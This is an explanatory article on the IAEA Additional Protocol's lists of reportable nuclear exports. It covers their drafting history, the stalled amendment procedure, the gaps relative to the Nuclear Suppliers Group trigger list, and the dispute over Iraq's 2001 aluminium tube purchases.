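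In 1992, the European Community had suggested that exporting states send their export licence information to the IAEA and to the receiving state. The IAEA could then ask the receiving state to confirm delivery. Many countries did not require import licences for equipment, so their governments could not easily say what had arrived. The Secretariat's first drafts of the protocol partly followed the Community's approach, requiring information on licence approvals, and on actual exports and imports "where available".

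In Committee 24, Spain wanted states to report only licences. China objected that a licensed export might never take place, and Iran agreed. In January 1997 Britain, Nigeria, the United States, Canada and New Zealand asked for information on both licences and actual exports. The Secretariat said it would like to know about licences granted and refused and about actual exports and imports, but that actual exports were more useful to it than licences. The final text requires states to report only actual exports. A state may give an expected date "as appropriate", which is probably a remnant of earlier drafts, where expected dates went with licence approvals.

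Information about refused licences was lost when the suppliers' export list became the protocol's list of declarable equipment. A refusal can show that someone tried and failed to buy sensitive equipment, but the protocol gives the IAEA no regular way to learn of it. The agency's voluntary substitute is its Procurement Outreach Programme, through which states and companies can report suspicious attempts to buy nuclear-related goods. *States' reporting of Annex II exports (AP) and the significance for safeguards* (2015), published by the European Commission's research centre, also argues that other licensing information would be valuable if states volunteered it.

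The committee split along different lines over imports. Germany, Egypt, Switzerland and Spain proposed dropping import reports, and Canada and South Korea agreed. Nine other countries, including the United States, Britain and Nigeria, opposed this. Austria wanted importing states to say how and where they would use each item, since otherwise the IAEA would lose track of it on arrival. The United States suggested as a compromise that states give this information when the IAEA asked for it. By January most speakers wanted an even narrower rule, under which the importing state would only confirm what the exporter had already reported.

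That became the rule, but the IAEA first printed it with a mistake. The 1997 text required the importing state to confirm information provided "in accordance with paragraph (a) above", but paragraph (a) covers that state's own exports. Read literally, the clause required a state to confirm its own reports. In October 1998 the IAEA corrected it to refer to information that "another State" had provided.

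Committee 24 did not adopt the European Community's idea of informing the importing government directly, so an exporting state has no duty to tell that government about a shipment. The importing government may first hear of a sale when the IAEA asks about it, and then has sixty days to find the equipment. Rosenthal and colleagues note that confirmation would be easier if the exporting state did inform the importing government.

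### Dual-use goods and technology

The Secretariat's first two drafts had a separate category for nuclear-related dual-use equipment and materials, with the Board to decide later what belonged in it. The third draft dropped the term, and states would instead have reported any "other equipment and non-nuclear material" that the Board might specify. That open category disappeared when the chairman moved the list into an annex. Iraq had relied on dual-use imports as well as specialised ones, so Annex II filled only part of the gap that the investigation had exposed.

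The drafters left room for dual-use goods. Annex II's title refers to "specified equipment and non-nuclear material", whereas the first draft had the word "nuclear" before "equipment". Sevini and colleagues say that this wording was deliberate, because it neither ties the annex to the suppliers' list nor rules out adding dual-use goods or equipment for making weapons later. In January 1997 Belgium proposed limiting the reporting duty to items "especially designed or prepared for nuclear uses". This would have excluded dual-use goods, but the committee did not adopt the proposal. The phrase now appears in individual entries, which the Board can amend, rather than in the article that creates the duty.

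Technology is also missing from Annex II. From 1995 the suppliers applied their controls to the technology for every item on the trigger list, meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use the item. This includes blueprints, manuals, training and consulting. A firm therefore needs its government's approval to export either centrifuges or drawings of them, but only exports of the centrifuges have to appear in an Annex II report.

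The protocol covers some technology indirectly, because states must declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle within their borders. This requirement does not cover knowledge they pass to other countries. To get some idea of those exchanges, the European Commission's research centre has searched scientific publications for international collaborations related to the activities in Annex I.

### How the IAEA checks the reports

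Unlike with nuclear material, the IAEA usually has only the exporter's report of an equipment shipment, and it must ask for the other half.

Suppose country A reports that in the first quarter it exported 200 frequency changers, which supply the current for centrifuge motors, to a plant in country B. The agency can ask B to confirm this. If B says that it received 150, or that it knows nothing about the shipment, the agency's analysts can ask A to amplify or clarify its report, or write to B about the discrepancy. If the answers do not resolve the discrepancy and B has identified the plant in its reply, the agency can ask to visit the plant.

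This works only if B has a protocol, because otherwise B has no duty to confirm anything. A's report is still useful without confirmation. Goodman and Stern add that export reports help with countries that have very little nuclear material, where inspectors seldom go, and with checking a state's first declaration under its protocol.

Even when both governments agree about a shipment, its size can be informative. Annex II notes that many stationary centrifuge parts are not difficult to make, but that a plant needs so many that the quantity can indicate their use. A few dozen motor parts might suit a laboratory, whereas several thousand would suggest an enrichment plant. If the buyer has declared no such plant, or only a small one, the agency has a reason to ask what the parts are for.

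The reports are much less useful for finding a sale that neither government mentions, so the analysts rely on trade data and other public information. They examine each source separately, then compare them all, considering how reliable and detailed each one is. Because a single customs record could easily be a mistake, the agency has a firmer basis for questioning the seller's government when several reliable sources match.

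### Why some exports go unreported

A report can be missing even when the government isn't hiding anything. Sevini and colleagues describe several common reasons for under-reporting, and the wording of Annex II probably contributes to each.

Governments sometimes leave out parts of larger plants because they don't think parts need a declaration. The suppliers had anticipated a similar problem in their own controls. Revision 2 begins with a general note that the transfer of component parts should not defeat the purpose of the list, although the suppliers admitted they were still looking for a workable definition of a part. Annex II omits this note but lists many components individually, so an official has to find the right entry, and a part without its own entry can easily be left out of the reports.

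States also omit some equipment that goes to a laboratory or a pilot project instead of a full-sized facility. The wording of some entries makes this mistake easy. The entry for solvent extractors, which separate plutonium and uranium from dissolved fuel, covers equipment "for use in a plant for the reprocessing of irradiated fuel". An official could reasonably conclude that a university laboratory is not a plant. The centrifuge entries are clearer because they cover components for use in gas centrifuges, wherever the centrifuges will be installed.

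Some entries are also too vague to apply with confidence. Sevini and colleagues give the example of equipment for cladding, the metal tubing that encloses nuclear fuel. Under the heading "Plants for the fabrication of fuel elements", Annex II says that such a plant includes equipment that seals the nuclear material inside its cladding. Unlike the headings for reprocessing and enrichment, this one does not mention separate equipment. The suppliers' version adds a note that governments will consider applying the controls to individual items as well as to whole sets. Annex II has no such note, so an official whose country exports one welding machine for sealing fuel rods has to guess whether it is declarable.

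## How the lists can be amended, and why they have not been since 1997

The chairman of Committee 24, which wrote the annexes, told delegates that the annexes would need review more often than the rest of the protocol. The committee therefore gave them a simpler amendment procedure, but nobody has used it in almost thirty years.

Article 16.b of the protocol lets the IAEA's Board of Governors amend either annex "upon the advice of an open-ended working group of experts", which the Board sets up. "Open-ended" means that any IAEA member may take part, including those without a seat on the Board. An amendment takes effect four months after the Board adopts it, and no government has to sign or ratify it. If the Board added centrifuge valves to Annex II on 1 March 2027, every state with a protocol on the standard text, including any that had argued against the change, would have to report its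 valve exports from 1 July onward.

### Who should approve a change

Committee 24 argued in 1996 about the Board's power to amend the lists, because the Board has only 35 seats and most countries hold one only some of the time. The Secretariat's first draft let the Board add items that the Secretariat had identified, with immediate effect. Its third draft required a two-thirds majority of the Board.

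Rosenthal and colleagues record objections from many governments. Spain, Mexico, Brazil and Turkey wanted the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all IAEA members, to approve changes as well. Spain said that parliaments might not accept the decisions of a body on which their country did not always sit. Egypt, Syria and the Czech Republic wanted each state to approve any change to its own obligations. Finland suggested that a change should bind a state after 90 days unless the state told the agency that it would not apply all or part of the change.

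In a working paper, Germany asked for each state's approval, but its delegates told the committee that this would be cumbersome and would leave states with different lists. Different lists would be a practical problem for the IAEA, which compares one state's reports with another's. If the seller's list included valves and the buyer's did not, the buyer's government would have no duty to confirm the sale.

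The Secretariat said it understood why parliaments disliked agreements that someone else could change. It answered that states increasingly accepted this for technical agreements, and that the Board's approval would be enough to show broad support.

Belgium had refused to accept a list that the Board could change alone, but in October 1996 it proposed the compromise that the Board set up an open-ended committee of experts to review the lists and advise it. This would avoid what Belgium called an "à la carte" protocol. Britain, France, Germany, Greece and Nigeria supported the idea. So did Spain and Japan, although they still wanted the General Conference to confirm the result.

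Delegates also disagreed about who should choose the experts. Austria suggested the Director General and Germany suggested the Board. Mayhew, in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), adds that some states wanted to admit only countries with protocols. In the end the committee let each interested country send its own expert and set no qualifications. It gave neither the General Conference nor individual states any power to approve or refuse an amendment. The only important change to the text after that was a delay of four months instead of three before amendments take effect, which Germany had requested.

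Countries outside the Board thus got a chance to speak but no vote. But the working group has to follow the Board's usual practice, which Goodman and Stern expect to mean consensus, so one determined participant, even one from outside the Board, could prevent a joint recommendation. The group could still send the Board a set of options to accept, rewrite or reject.

### Committee 25 and the calls for a review

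When the Board approved the model protocol in 1997, it agreed to set up a working group whenever someone proposed an amendment. Goodman and Stern found that by 2023 nobody had formally proposed one.

The lists came closest to being amended in Committee 25, which the Board created in 2005 to consider ways of strengthening safeguards. Any IAEA member could attend, and the committee had two years. In 2006 the Secretariat told the committee that a review of the annexes would be useful and suggested that it ask the Board for a working group. According to Sevini and colleagues, the Secretariat then wrote in a second note that more activities and items might be added to the annexes to reflect new technology and give a complete picture of each state's nuclear work. The committee also considered neptunium and americium, two elements that could in theory fuel a nuclear explosive.

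After six meetings, Committee 25 had not agreed on a single recommendation. Mayhew blames the politics that drove it from the outset, and Sevini and colleagues call it a template for how not to run a technical review. Its failure is weak evidence about the annexes, because a committee that agreed on nothing may have had no particular objection to new entries.

The subject came up again at an IAEA safeguards symposium in November 2022. Goodman and Stern cite Mayhew's paper, another on the views of the agency's Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, and a third on six countries' experience with the protocol. In May 2023 a conference panel, summarised by Sevini and colleagues, said that updating Annex II to match the current trigger list would be relatively easy and well worth doing. Goodman and Stern made a similar case at the same conference.

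Governments have said less about amending the annexes. In May 2024 eleven of them, including Australia, Canada and Sweden, submitted the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024) to a meeting preparing the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They asked that the export list which triggers safeguards be reviewed regularly to keep up with technology, and that every state conclude an Additional Protocol. None of their 98 recommendations mentions amending the protocol's annexes. At the review conference itself, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) described how it keeps its own lists current. As far as public documents show, nobody has formally proposed an amendment to the annexes since 2023, and the Board has not set up a working group.

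### What the suppliers have added

The 48 supplier governments revise their lists by consensus. According to their own description in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the present system dates from a three-year review of the trigger list and the dual-use list that ended in 2013 with 54 amendments. The group then created a standing body of technical experts. When the group's policy committee asks, these experts consider whether to add or delete entries and whether any technical limits have become obsolete.

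Annex II corresponds most closely to Revision 2 of the trigger list, from October 1995. The list had reached Revision 14 by 2019. The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on another update in July 2023 and published it as *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023). As of mid-2026, the latest list change on the group's home page was to the dual-use list, in July 2025.

Many revisions only tidied the wording. Sevini and colleagues count ten items that the suppliers added to the trigger list between 1997 and 2019 and that Annex II still lacks:

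| Year | Added item | Trigger-list entry | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Nuclear reactor internals | 1.8 | Support and guide the parts inside the reactor vessel |
| 1997 | Heat exchangers | 1.9 | Take heat out of the reactor's coolant |
| 1997 | Neutron detectors | 1.10 | Measure neutrons in and around the reactor core |
| 1997 | Complete heavy water upgrade systems or columns | 6.8 | Raise the purity of heavy water |
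| 2000 | Systems for converting uranium dioxide to uranium tetrachloride | 7.1.9 | Make the feed for electromagnetic enrichment |
| 2007 | Special shut-off and control valves | 5.2.3 | Control the flow of uranium gas in a centrifuge plant |
| 2013 | External thermal shields | 1.11 | Reduce heat loss from the reactor vessel |
| 2013 | Neutron measurement systems for process control | 3.5 | Track fissile material in the tanks of a reprocessing plant |
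| 2013 | Solidification or liquefaction stations | 5.2.1.c | Turn uranium gas into a liquid or solid to remove it from the plant |
| 2013 | Ammonia synthesis converters or synthesis units | 6.9 | Return ammonia to the towers of a heavy water plant |

Four of the ten date from 1997, so Annex II fell behind the suppliers' list in the same year that the Board approved it.

The 2007 valves regulate or shut off the flow of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, to and from individual machines. Because the gas corrodes ordinary metals and the machines run under vacuum, the valves can be told apart from those used in other industries. In a 2022 study, Mayhew argues that a state with a centrifuge programme would certainly have to make or import them. Annex II covers the pipes that carry the gas but not the valves, so governments have no duty to report valve exports.

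The tetrachloride systems matter because Iraq's secret programme used electromagnetic separators, which take uranium tetrachloride as their feed. Annex II covers the separators but omits the equipment for making the feed. The suppliers corrected this in their own list in 2000. Although states negotiated the protocol because of Iraq, it still omits this equipment.

Ammonia converters are used in one of the two commercially proven ways of making heavy water. In this process, tall towers extract deuterium from a mixture of nitrogen and hydrogen, and a converter on top of each tower turns the remaining gas back into ammonia. Annex II lists the towers, pumps, burners and other specialised parts of the plant, but not the converters. This gap is probably smaller than the others, because a buyer starting from nothing would also need the towers, which the seller's government would have to report.

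Some of the additions clarify old entries more than they extend them. For example, Annex II's entry on pressure vessels already includes a note that reactor internals may be of concern even when a different company supplies them. But counting only new items leaves out changes to existing entries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says its 2010–13 review raised the maximum diameter of gas centrifuges on the trigger list from 400 to 650 millimetres. Annex II's range for rotor tubes is still 75 to 400 millimetres.

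The old diameter also affects Annex I, which borrows its definition of rotor tubes from Annex II. Suppose a factory makes tubes 500 millimetres wide for enriching uranium and sells some of them abroad. A government that follows the current trigger list must require safeguards before it licenses the sale. But the protocol, read literally, does not oblige that government to report the exported tubes or to declare the factory for making them.

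### What copying the current trigger list would miss

Mayhew examined 38 technologies and wrote detailed case studies of twelve. Several of these gaps would remain even if the Board copied all ten additions into Annex II.

Electrorefiners, for example, use an electric current to recover uranium from used fuel. Annex II doesn't mention them. It describes reprocessing mainly in terms of Purex, the standard method, which dissolves the fuel in acid. A few countries with large nuclear industries are developing electrorefining for advanced reactors. An entry would need careful wording, because the term also covers equipment for refining gold and silver. Mayhew suggests that shielding and a corrosion-resistant vessel could help distinguish nuclear electrorefiners.

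Annex II lists "pumps" that move a reactor's coolant, but it is unclear whether this entry covers the gas circulators that some reactors use. An exporting government could reasonably treat a circulator as a kind of pump or decide that the entry covers only machines for liquids. The entry also refers to an American engineering standard that has changed since 1997. When Mayhew wrote, only about three percent of the world's commercial reactors used gas as a coolant, all of them in Britain and close to retirement, but eight advanced gas-cooled designs were at various stages and China was completing one.

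Annex II exempts the export of "zero energy reactors", which it defines as those designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. Mayhew sees two weaknesses in this exemption. A state could gradually collect small amounts of plutonium for laboratory work. And a reactor running on thorium makes uranium-233 instead of plutonium, so the exemption, read literally, could cover a large thorium reactor even though uranium-233 could also fuel a weapon.

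The practical risk from the exemption is small. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon, and a reactor at the limit would need eighty years to make that much. Mayhew accepts that a state could hardly import and run any reactor undetected, because it must report the reactor under its safeguards agreement. He argues only that there was never a good reason to leave these exports out.

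A more serious gap that Mayhew identifies is that Annex I does not cover operating an accelerator-driven system. Such a system fires a particle beam at a target to supply neutrons to a reactor core that cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Mayhew cites a 2013 Swedish government report, which estimated that one could make three or four kilograms of plutonium a year, or enough for a weapon in two to three years. The system does not have to be on a declared nuclear site.

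A review could also shorten the lists. Nuclear-grade graphite has become much easier to obtain since 1997, and Mayhew thinks experts might conclude that reports on it no longer help the IAEA. He also questions an entry on handling liquid uranium metal, because the enrichment process that involves it is hardly used.

### Why nobody has proposed a change

Distrust of the suppliers is part of the reason the lists have not been amended since 1997. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, report that the suppliers present their group as a provider of public goods, while developing states have criticised it. In their own 2026 account, the suppliers acknowledge that those outside the group worry about losing the benefits of nuclear technology and about rules being made without them.

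This makes the easiest technical reform, copying the current trigger list, politically awkward. Copying it would save years of drafting, but it would also turn two decades of the suppliers' private decisions into duties for everyone else. Mayhew points out that the Board could avoid appearing to follow the suppliers, because Annex II became an independent document once the committee adopted it. A working group could choose entries based on what the IAEA needs to know. But it would then have to negotiate definitions that the suppliers have already settled, and many of the people who know the equipment best would still come from supplier countries.

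Sevini and colleagues also mention the worry that amendments would force governments to change their national law. American regulations, for instance, repeat the Annex I text almost word for word, so the US government would have to rewrite them within four months of the Board's decision. A country whose parliament has to pass the change might miss that deadline. But supplier governments already update their export rules as the trigger list changes, and a new reporting rule would add little to that work. The legal work therefore does not explain very well why these governments, which have the most to report, have not proposed an amendment.

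The third explanation, according to Sevini and colleagues, is that the Secretariat and the member states would each prefer the other to make the first move. The Secretariat risks a public refusal by its own governing body, as in Committee 25. A government that proposes an amendment may look as if it is acting for the suppliers or against a particular country. The procedure also becomes harder to use the longer it goes unused. Goodman and Stern note that states now regard the "simplified" process as a significant hurdle, and Mayhew fears that merely invoking it will eventually become a political act.

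The benefits of an update are also uncertain. Two of the 2022 symposium papers asked the Secretariat to explain what difference it would make, and Goodman and Stern propose that supplier countries assess whether the old list leaves significant gaps. These requests suggest that nobody has yet measured what the IAEA loses by using the old list. The valves are missing from Annex II, but it is much harder to show that their absence has hidden a plant.

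An amendment would be difficult to pass, probably because of distrust, but nobody has found out how difficult because states are reluctant to go first. The only test came almost twenty years ago in Committee 25, where amendment was one item on a long and divisive agenda.

### A fixed text or a reference to a changing list

The drafters could have avoided the amendment procedure by requiring states to report exports of anything on the suppliers' list "as amended". The Secretariat had wanted similar wording for the voluntary scheme. Under such a clause, the centrifuge valves would have become reportable soon after 2007.

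The suppliers' list has no legal force of its own, and each participating government puts it into national law. If the Additional Protocol had referred to the list, every revision would bind states that had no say in it. Forty-eight governments, meeting in private, would now be writing duties for about 146 states with protocols, and a country outside the group would learn of a new duty when the suppliers announced it.

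Tying the reporting duty to the suppliers' lists would also not always suit the IAEA's purposes. The suppliers sometimes narrow their controls, as they did with an entry for platinised catalysts on the dual-use list, and the reporting duty would then narrow too. A supplier may have good reasons to stop requiring licences for a common product even though reports of large shipments would still interest the IAEA.

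A list that refers to a changing document also needs a rule for when each change takes effect. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines* page, the group posts changes each year, treats these postings as preliminary, and sends a combined version to the IAEA every three years. Governments may apply changes after the yearly posting or wait for the IAEA's publication. Without a fixed date, a seller could be using the new list while the buyer's government still used the old one.

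A fixed text gives every state the same duties and makes reports from different years easier to compare. It also protects states from new obligations they have not accepted. But the text becomes less accurate each year, and exporters and their governments have to work with two lists. A valve maker in a supplier country checks the current trigger list to see whether it needs a licence, while its government checks definitions from the 1990s to see whether it must report the sale.

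Article 16.b was meant to combine the advantages of both, with the Board deciding which changes to adopt. The voluntary scheme suggests that Board approval need not be slow, since the Board adopted both sets of changes to that list within eight months of the suppliers publishing them. Each time, the Secretariat brought a specific change to the Board soon after the suppliers made it, the Board did not need a working group, and no state had to report anything it did not want to. Article 16.b sets no schedule for reviews and requires no one to start one. Mayhew proposes that the Board review the annexes regularly, whether or not it expects to change them, and perhaps keep a standing group of experts for the purpose.

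### Informal talks and the voluntary list

Sevini and colleagues recommend starting informal talks long before anyone invokes Article 16.b. The Secretariat would first talk with a few countries that have the relevant technology, perhaps through the programmes in which member states give the IAEA technical help. It would gradually bring in more countries and finally brief all interested members. The Board would set up the formal working group only if the briefing showed wide support. Supportive governments could meanwhile raise the subject in their statements to the Board, and the Secretariat could explain what information it is not getting.

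This would let experts correct bad definitions before diplomats defended or attacked them, and an early failure would do little harm. The weak point is the choice of participants, because if a small group of technology holders drafts the changes, other countries could fairly complain that suppliers were again writing the lists. Mayhew warns that the Board is unlikely to accept recommendations its members have never seen, and that experts in national capitals would need to follow the work. The Secretariat would probably do better to include some importing countries from the start, even if this slowed the technical discussion. Sevini and colleagues also consider it risky to mention the annexes too soon in the General Conference's annual safeguards resolution, because new wording could reopen the whole text.

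Goodman and Stern suggest reviving the voluntary reporting scheme and updating its list. The Board can change that list without an Article 16.b working group, and governments that object need not take part. Goodman and Stern hope that voluntary reporting will come first and the compulsory list will follow, as happened in the 1990s.

The proposal fits the trade in the missing items fairly well, because the countries most likely to export them already license those exports. If those governments reported voluntarily, the IAEA could receive much of the information without imposing obligations on other countries. It could then show sceptical members whether it had used reports on valves or converters to answer a question about a country's programme.

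But the Board would still have to approve the new list, so the same disagreements could arise. Few of the scheme's participants send reports, and voluntary reports would not oblige an importing state to confirm a shipment of valves. A longer export list would also not cover the activities missing from Annex I. Governments could also treat a working voluntary scheme as a reason not to amend the protocol.

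## Deciding whether an item matches a list entry: Iraq's aluminium tubes

Under any version of a list, someone has to decide whether a particular shipment is on it. From April 2001 until the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American intelligence agencies argued over Iraq's attempt to buy a large number of aluminium tubes. They knew the tubes' dimensions to a tenth of a millimetre but still disagreed, because tubes of that size could be used in either gas centrifuges or rockets.

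### What the rotor-tube entry requires

Entry 5.1.1(b) of Annex II, on which Annex I also relies, describes the rotor tube of a gas centrifuge. A tube matches the entry if it meets four conditions:

- the wall is no more than 12 millimetres thick
- the diameter is between 75 and 400 millimetres
- the material is one of the strong, light ones in the accompanying note
- the tube is "especially designed or prepared" for use in a gas centrifuge

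For aluminium alloys, the note sets a minimum tensile strength of 0.46 × 10⁹ newtons per square metre, or 460 megapascals. Tensile strength is the pull per unit of area that breaks the metal, and it limits how fast a rotor can spin. The stress in a thin spinning ring is roughly the material's density multiplied by the square of the rim's speed. The IAEA's text gives a rough minimum speed of 300 metres per second for a centrifuge. Aluminium alloys have a density of about 2,800 kilograms per cubic metre, so the stress at that speed is about 250 megapascals. A ring made from an alloy that only just met the minimum strength would burst at about 405 metres per second.

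Inspectors can measure a tube's wall thickness and diameter with callipers and its strength with a laboratory test, but no instrument can show whether it was "especially designed or prepared" for a centrifuge. The suppliers took that phrase from Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article 18 of the Additional Protocol defines ten terms, including "site" and "facility", but does not define this phrase.

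The phrase excludes ordinary industrial goods from the reports. Manufacturers use strong aluminium tubing in aircraft and many other products, and without the phrase a government would have to report every export of such tubing in the listed sizes. But the test is subjective, as American delegates complained in 1997.

Suppose a factory makes tubes from a buyer's drawing. If the buyer's engineers designed them as centrifuge rotors, the tubes are arguably "especially designed" for a centrifuge, even if the factory doesn't know their purpose. Identical tubes designed as rocket bodies are not. The word "prepared" probably covers ordinary tubing that someone buys and machines into rotors. The exporting government sees only the tubes and the buyer's explanation. American export rules for AI chips have a similar purpose test, which depends on whether the maker designed or marketed a chip for data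 centers.

### The order for 60,000 tubes

The fullest public account of the Iraqi order is in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes (from Hong Kong, according to The New York Times). Iraq wanted them made of a high-strength alloy, 7075-T6, with an outside diameter of 81 millimetres, an inside diameter of 74.4 millimetres, walls 3.3 millimetres thick and a length of 900 millimetres. It also wanted the supplier to anodise the tubes (give them a protective oxide coating) and wrap each one in wax paper.

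In June 2001, authorities in a country not named in the published report seized a first shipment of about 2,000 tubes. Iraq kept looking for suppliers and sometimes asked for more than 100,000.

The agencies had disagreed about the tubes before the seizure. On 10 April the CIA wrote that they "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The next day the Energy Department, which employs most of the American government's nuclear experts, judged that another use was more likely, perhaps rockets, although it had not yet found a use that matched the specifications exactly. By 9 May it had found such a use, an 81-millimetre rocket for which Iraq had bought similar tubes years earlier.

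In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, most of the agencies considered the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its enrichment programme. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. Albright (2003), in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*, recalls that President George W. Bush and senior officials still widely described the tubes as key centrifuge components before the war.

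### The case for centrifuges

The CIA did not publish a detailed argument until August 2002. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Ground Intelligence Center, the army's specialists in conventional weapons, supported the CIA.

Much of the argument was about precision. Iraq had specified tight tolerances, meaning that it would accept only small deviations from the stated dimensions. The army's analysts compared these with the tolerances for American rockets and concluded that no rocket they knew of needed such exact tubes. They also thought the tubes would make poor rocket bodies because the walls were about twice as thick as those of the small rockets they knew. The CIA added that Iraq was willing to pay up to $17.50 a tube, used companies in other countries to hide its purchases, and had tested tubes under internal pressure that produced about the same stress as in a spinning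 centrifuge rotor. One of the CIA's sources reported that Saddam Hussein was following the purchase closely.

The CIA also saw a likeness to two old centrifuge designs. One was by Jesse Beams, who worked on centrifuges for the American bomb programme in the Second World War, and the other by Gernot Zippe, who had published a description of his laboratory machines. The Senate committee compiled the dimensions that were available at the time:

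| Tube | Length (mm) | Inside diameter (mm) | Outside diameter (mm) | Wall (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq tried to buy in 2001 | 900 | 74.4 | 81 | 3.3 |
| Rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | 900 | 74.4 | 81 | 3.3 |
| Beams rotor | about 900 | 69.85 | 76.2 | 3.175 |
| Closest Zippe rotor | 332 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 1 |
| Rotor of Iraq's early oil centrifuge | 651 | 84 | 96 | 6 |

The inside diameter of Iraq's tubes is within 0.2 millimetres of that of Zippe's rotor, while their length and wall thickness are close to those of Beams's. No centrifuge rotor in the table matches the tubes in every dimension, and the CIA's analysts could not tell the committee's staff which design they expected Iraq to use. The version of this table in the October 2002 estimate left out the rocket tubes and gave Zippe's wall thickness as 2.8 millimetres. Energy Department analysts contacted Zippe, who confirmed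 that his rotor walls were never thicker than 1 millimetre.

Finally, the CIA had contractors spin the tubes. The October estimate reported that one tube had reached 60,000 revolutions per minute without being balanced first. At that rate, the rim of a tube 81 millimetres wide moves at about 250 metres per second, which is below the figure in Annex II. In later tests a balanced tube ran at 90,000 revolutions per minute, or about 380 metres per second, which is above that figure.

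The CIA issued a corrected account of those tests in May 2003. Only one of the 31 tests reached 90,000 rpm with no visible deformation, and it lasted 65 minutes. Three other samples went slightly faster and deformed. Energy Department analysts said that a rotor meant to run for years at 90,000 rpm should survive about 20 percent more, or 108,000 rpm. The tubes that the contractors ran to failure failed between 96,000 and 100,100 rpm. One analyst compared the test to revving a car engine briefly and concluding that the car could cross the country at that speed.

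### The case for rockets

In 1996 the IAEA found more than 66,000 tubes at the Nasser works in Baghdad, where Iraq made rockets. Iraq declared that they were made of 7075-T6 aluminium and meant for its Nasser 81 rocket, a copy of the Italian Medusa. The tubes it ordered five years later had exactly the same dimensions, as the table shows. This match was the strongest piece of evidence on either side, because a centrifuge designer would have had no reason to choose all the dimensions of an existing rocket's tubes.

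The army's rocket specialists did not use this evidence. The Robb–Silberman commission, which President Bush appointed to investigate the intelligence failure, found in its *Case Study* (2005) that their two main analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser rocket. The Energy Department had published the dimensions in a paper in August 2001, but the analysts said they never received it. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the Medusa's specifications, but in September 2002 the agency rejected the idea as unnecessary. However, the agency's centrifuge analyst told the Senate committee's staff that two attempts to get information from the foreign government had failed.

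The alloy was also consistent with rockets. American rocket engineers told the committee's staff that high-strength aluminium is the usual choice for cheap rockets worldwide, and that the Iraqi tubes were "perfectly usable". They agreed that the tolerances were tighter than necessary but thought inexperienced engineers might well ask for them. The Energy Department noted that the specifications for the American Mark-66 rocket include 25 pages of tolerances, which the army's comparison had left out. It also found the price unremarkable. An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a similar tube without the tight tolerances.

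The tubes had serious faults as centrifuge parts. Their walls were more than three times as thick as those of a modern aluminium rotor, so Iraq would have had to machine them down, removing the smooth inner surface it had specifically requested. The coating was also unnecessary in a centrifuge, because bare aluminium resists uranium hexafluoride. On a rocket, the coating prevents corrosion, which had ruined many of Iraq's older tubes because they were stored outdoors.

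Using the tubes in centrifuges would also have meant abandoning a better design. Before 1991, German engineers helped Iraq build a centrifuge with a carbon-fibre rotor. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which tested the tubes for the CIA, estimated that this machine could separate four to five times as much uranium as one with an 81-millimetre aluminium rotor. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the aluminium machines to make enough uranium for one weapon a year. One Energy Department analyst told the committee's staff that if Iraq really meant to do this, "we should just give them the tubes".

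The agencies even drew opposite conclusions from the size of the order. The Energy Department thought 60,000 tubes were far too many for centrifuges, since making that many centrifuges at 20 a day would take more than a decade. The CIA replied that Iraq habitually ordered more than it needed, to be sure of getting enough good ones. The army's analysts thought 60,000 were too few for rockets, because an army at war could fire them all in less than a week. They did not know that Iraq had held 160,000 such tubes in 1989. Analysts can use quantity as a clue only if they know how many items the alternative use would need.

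The parts Iraq was not buying are more informative. Each rotor needs two end caps and two bearings, among many other parts, but the Senate committee received no intelligence that Iraq was trying to buy any of them in the thousands.

The dissenters disagreed about the rest of Iraq's nuclear activity. The State Department's bureau saw no convincing case that Iraq had restarted its weapons programme. The Energy Department believed for other reasons that it had, but still thought the tubes were probably not part of the programme.

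### What inspectors found in Iraq

Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and could look for evidence that laboratory tests of the tubes could not provide. In January 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council that the tubes appeared consistent with Iraq's explanation that they were for rockets, and would not suit centrifuges unless Iraq modified them. He added that the investigation was continuing.

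At the Nasser works, the inspectors saw Iraqi workers making rockets from the old tubes and counted about 13,000 finished rockets. Iraqi staff said they would run out of undamaged tubes within 12 to 18 months. An engineer explained that the ministry had ordered improvements to the rocket without major changes to its design, and that tighter tolerances were one of the few improvements available. The IAEA could check this explanation because each change needed approval up to the minister, and the inspectors matched the approvals to the requests that Iraq then sent to suppliers.

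On 7 March ElBaradei reported that extensive field work and document analysis had produced no evidence of any use except rockets, and that the agency had "a coherent picture of attempted purchases and intended usage". The IAEA's experts told the committee's staff that adapting the tubes for a centrifuge would take years of skilled work and that many facts did not fit that explanation, whereas the rocket explanation fitted everything they had found. Meanwhile, the CIA told senior officials that the rockets were probably a cover story.

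After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched the country for banned weapons, investigated the tubes again. According to the Robb–Silberman commission, the group concluded that the rocket programme best explained the purchases, and that Iraq's work on centrifuges had essentially ended in 1991. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had run Iraq's enrichment programme, said that making rotors from such tubes was possible but impractical.

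The rocket explanation left a few questions unanswered. In the months before the war, Iraq accepted lower-quality tubes from its own factories while still trying to buy precise ones abroad, which cast doubt on whether the rockets needed the precision. The Survey Group attributed this to inefficiency and fear. The head of the military industries made unreasonable demands, and engineers tightened specifications partly to look as if they were solving the rockets' accuracy problems.

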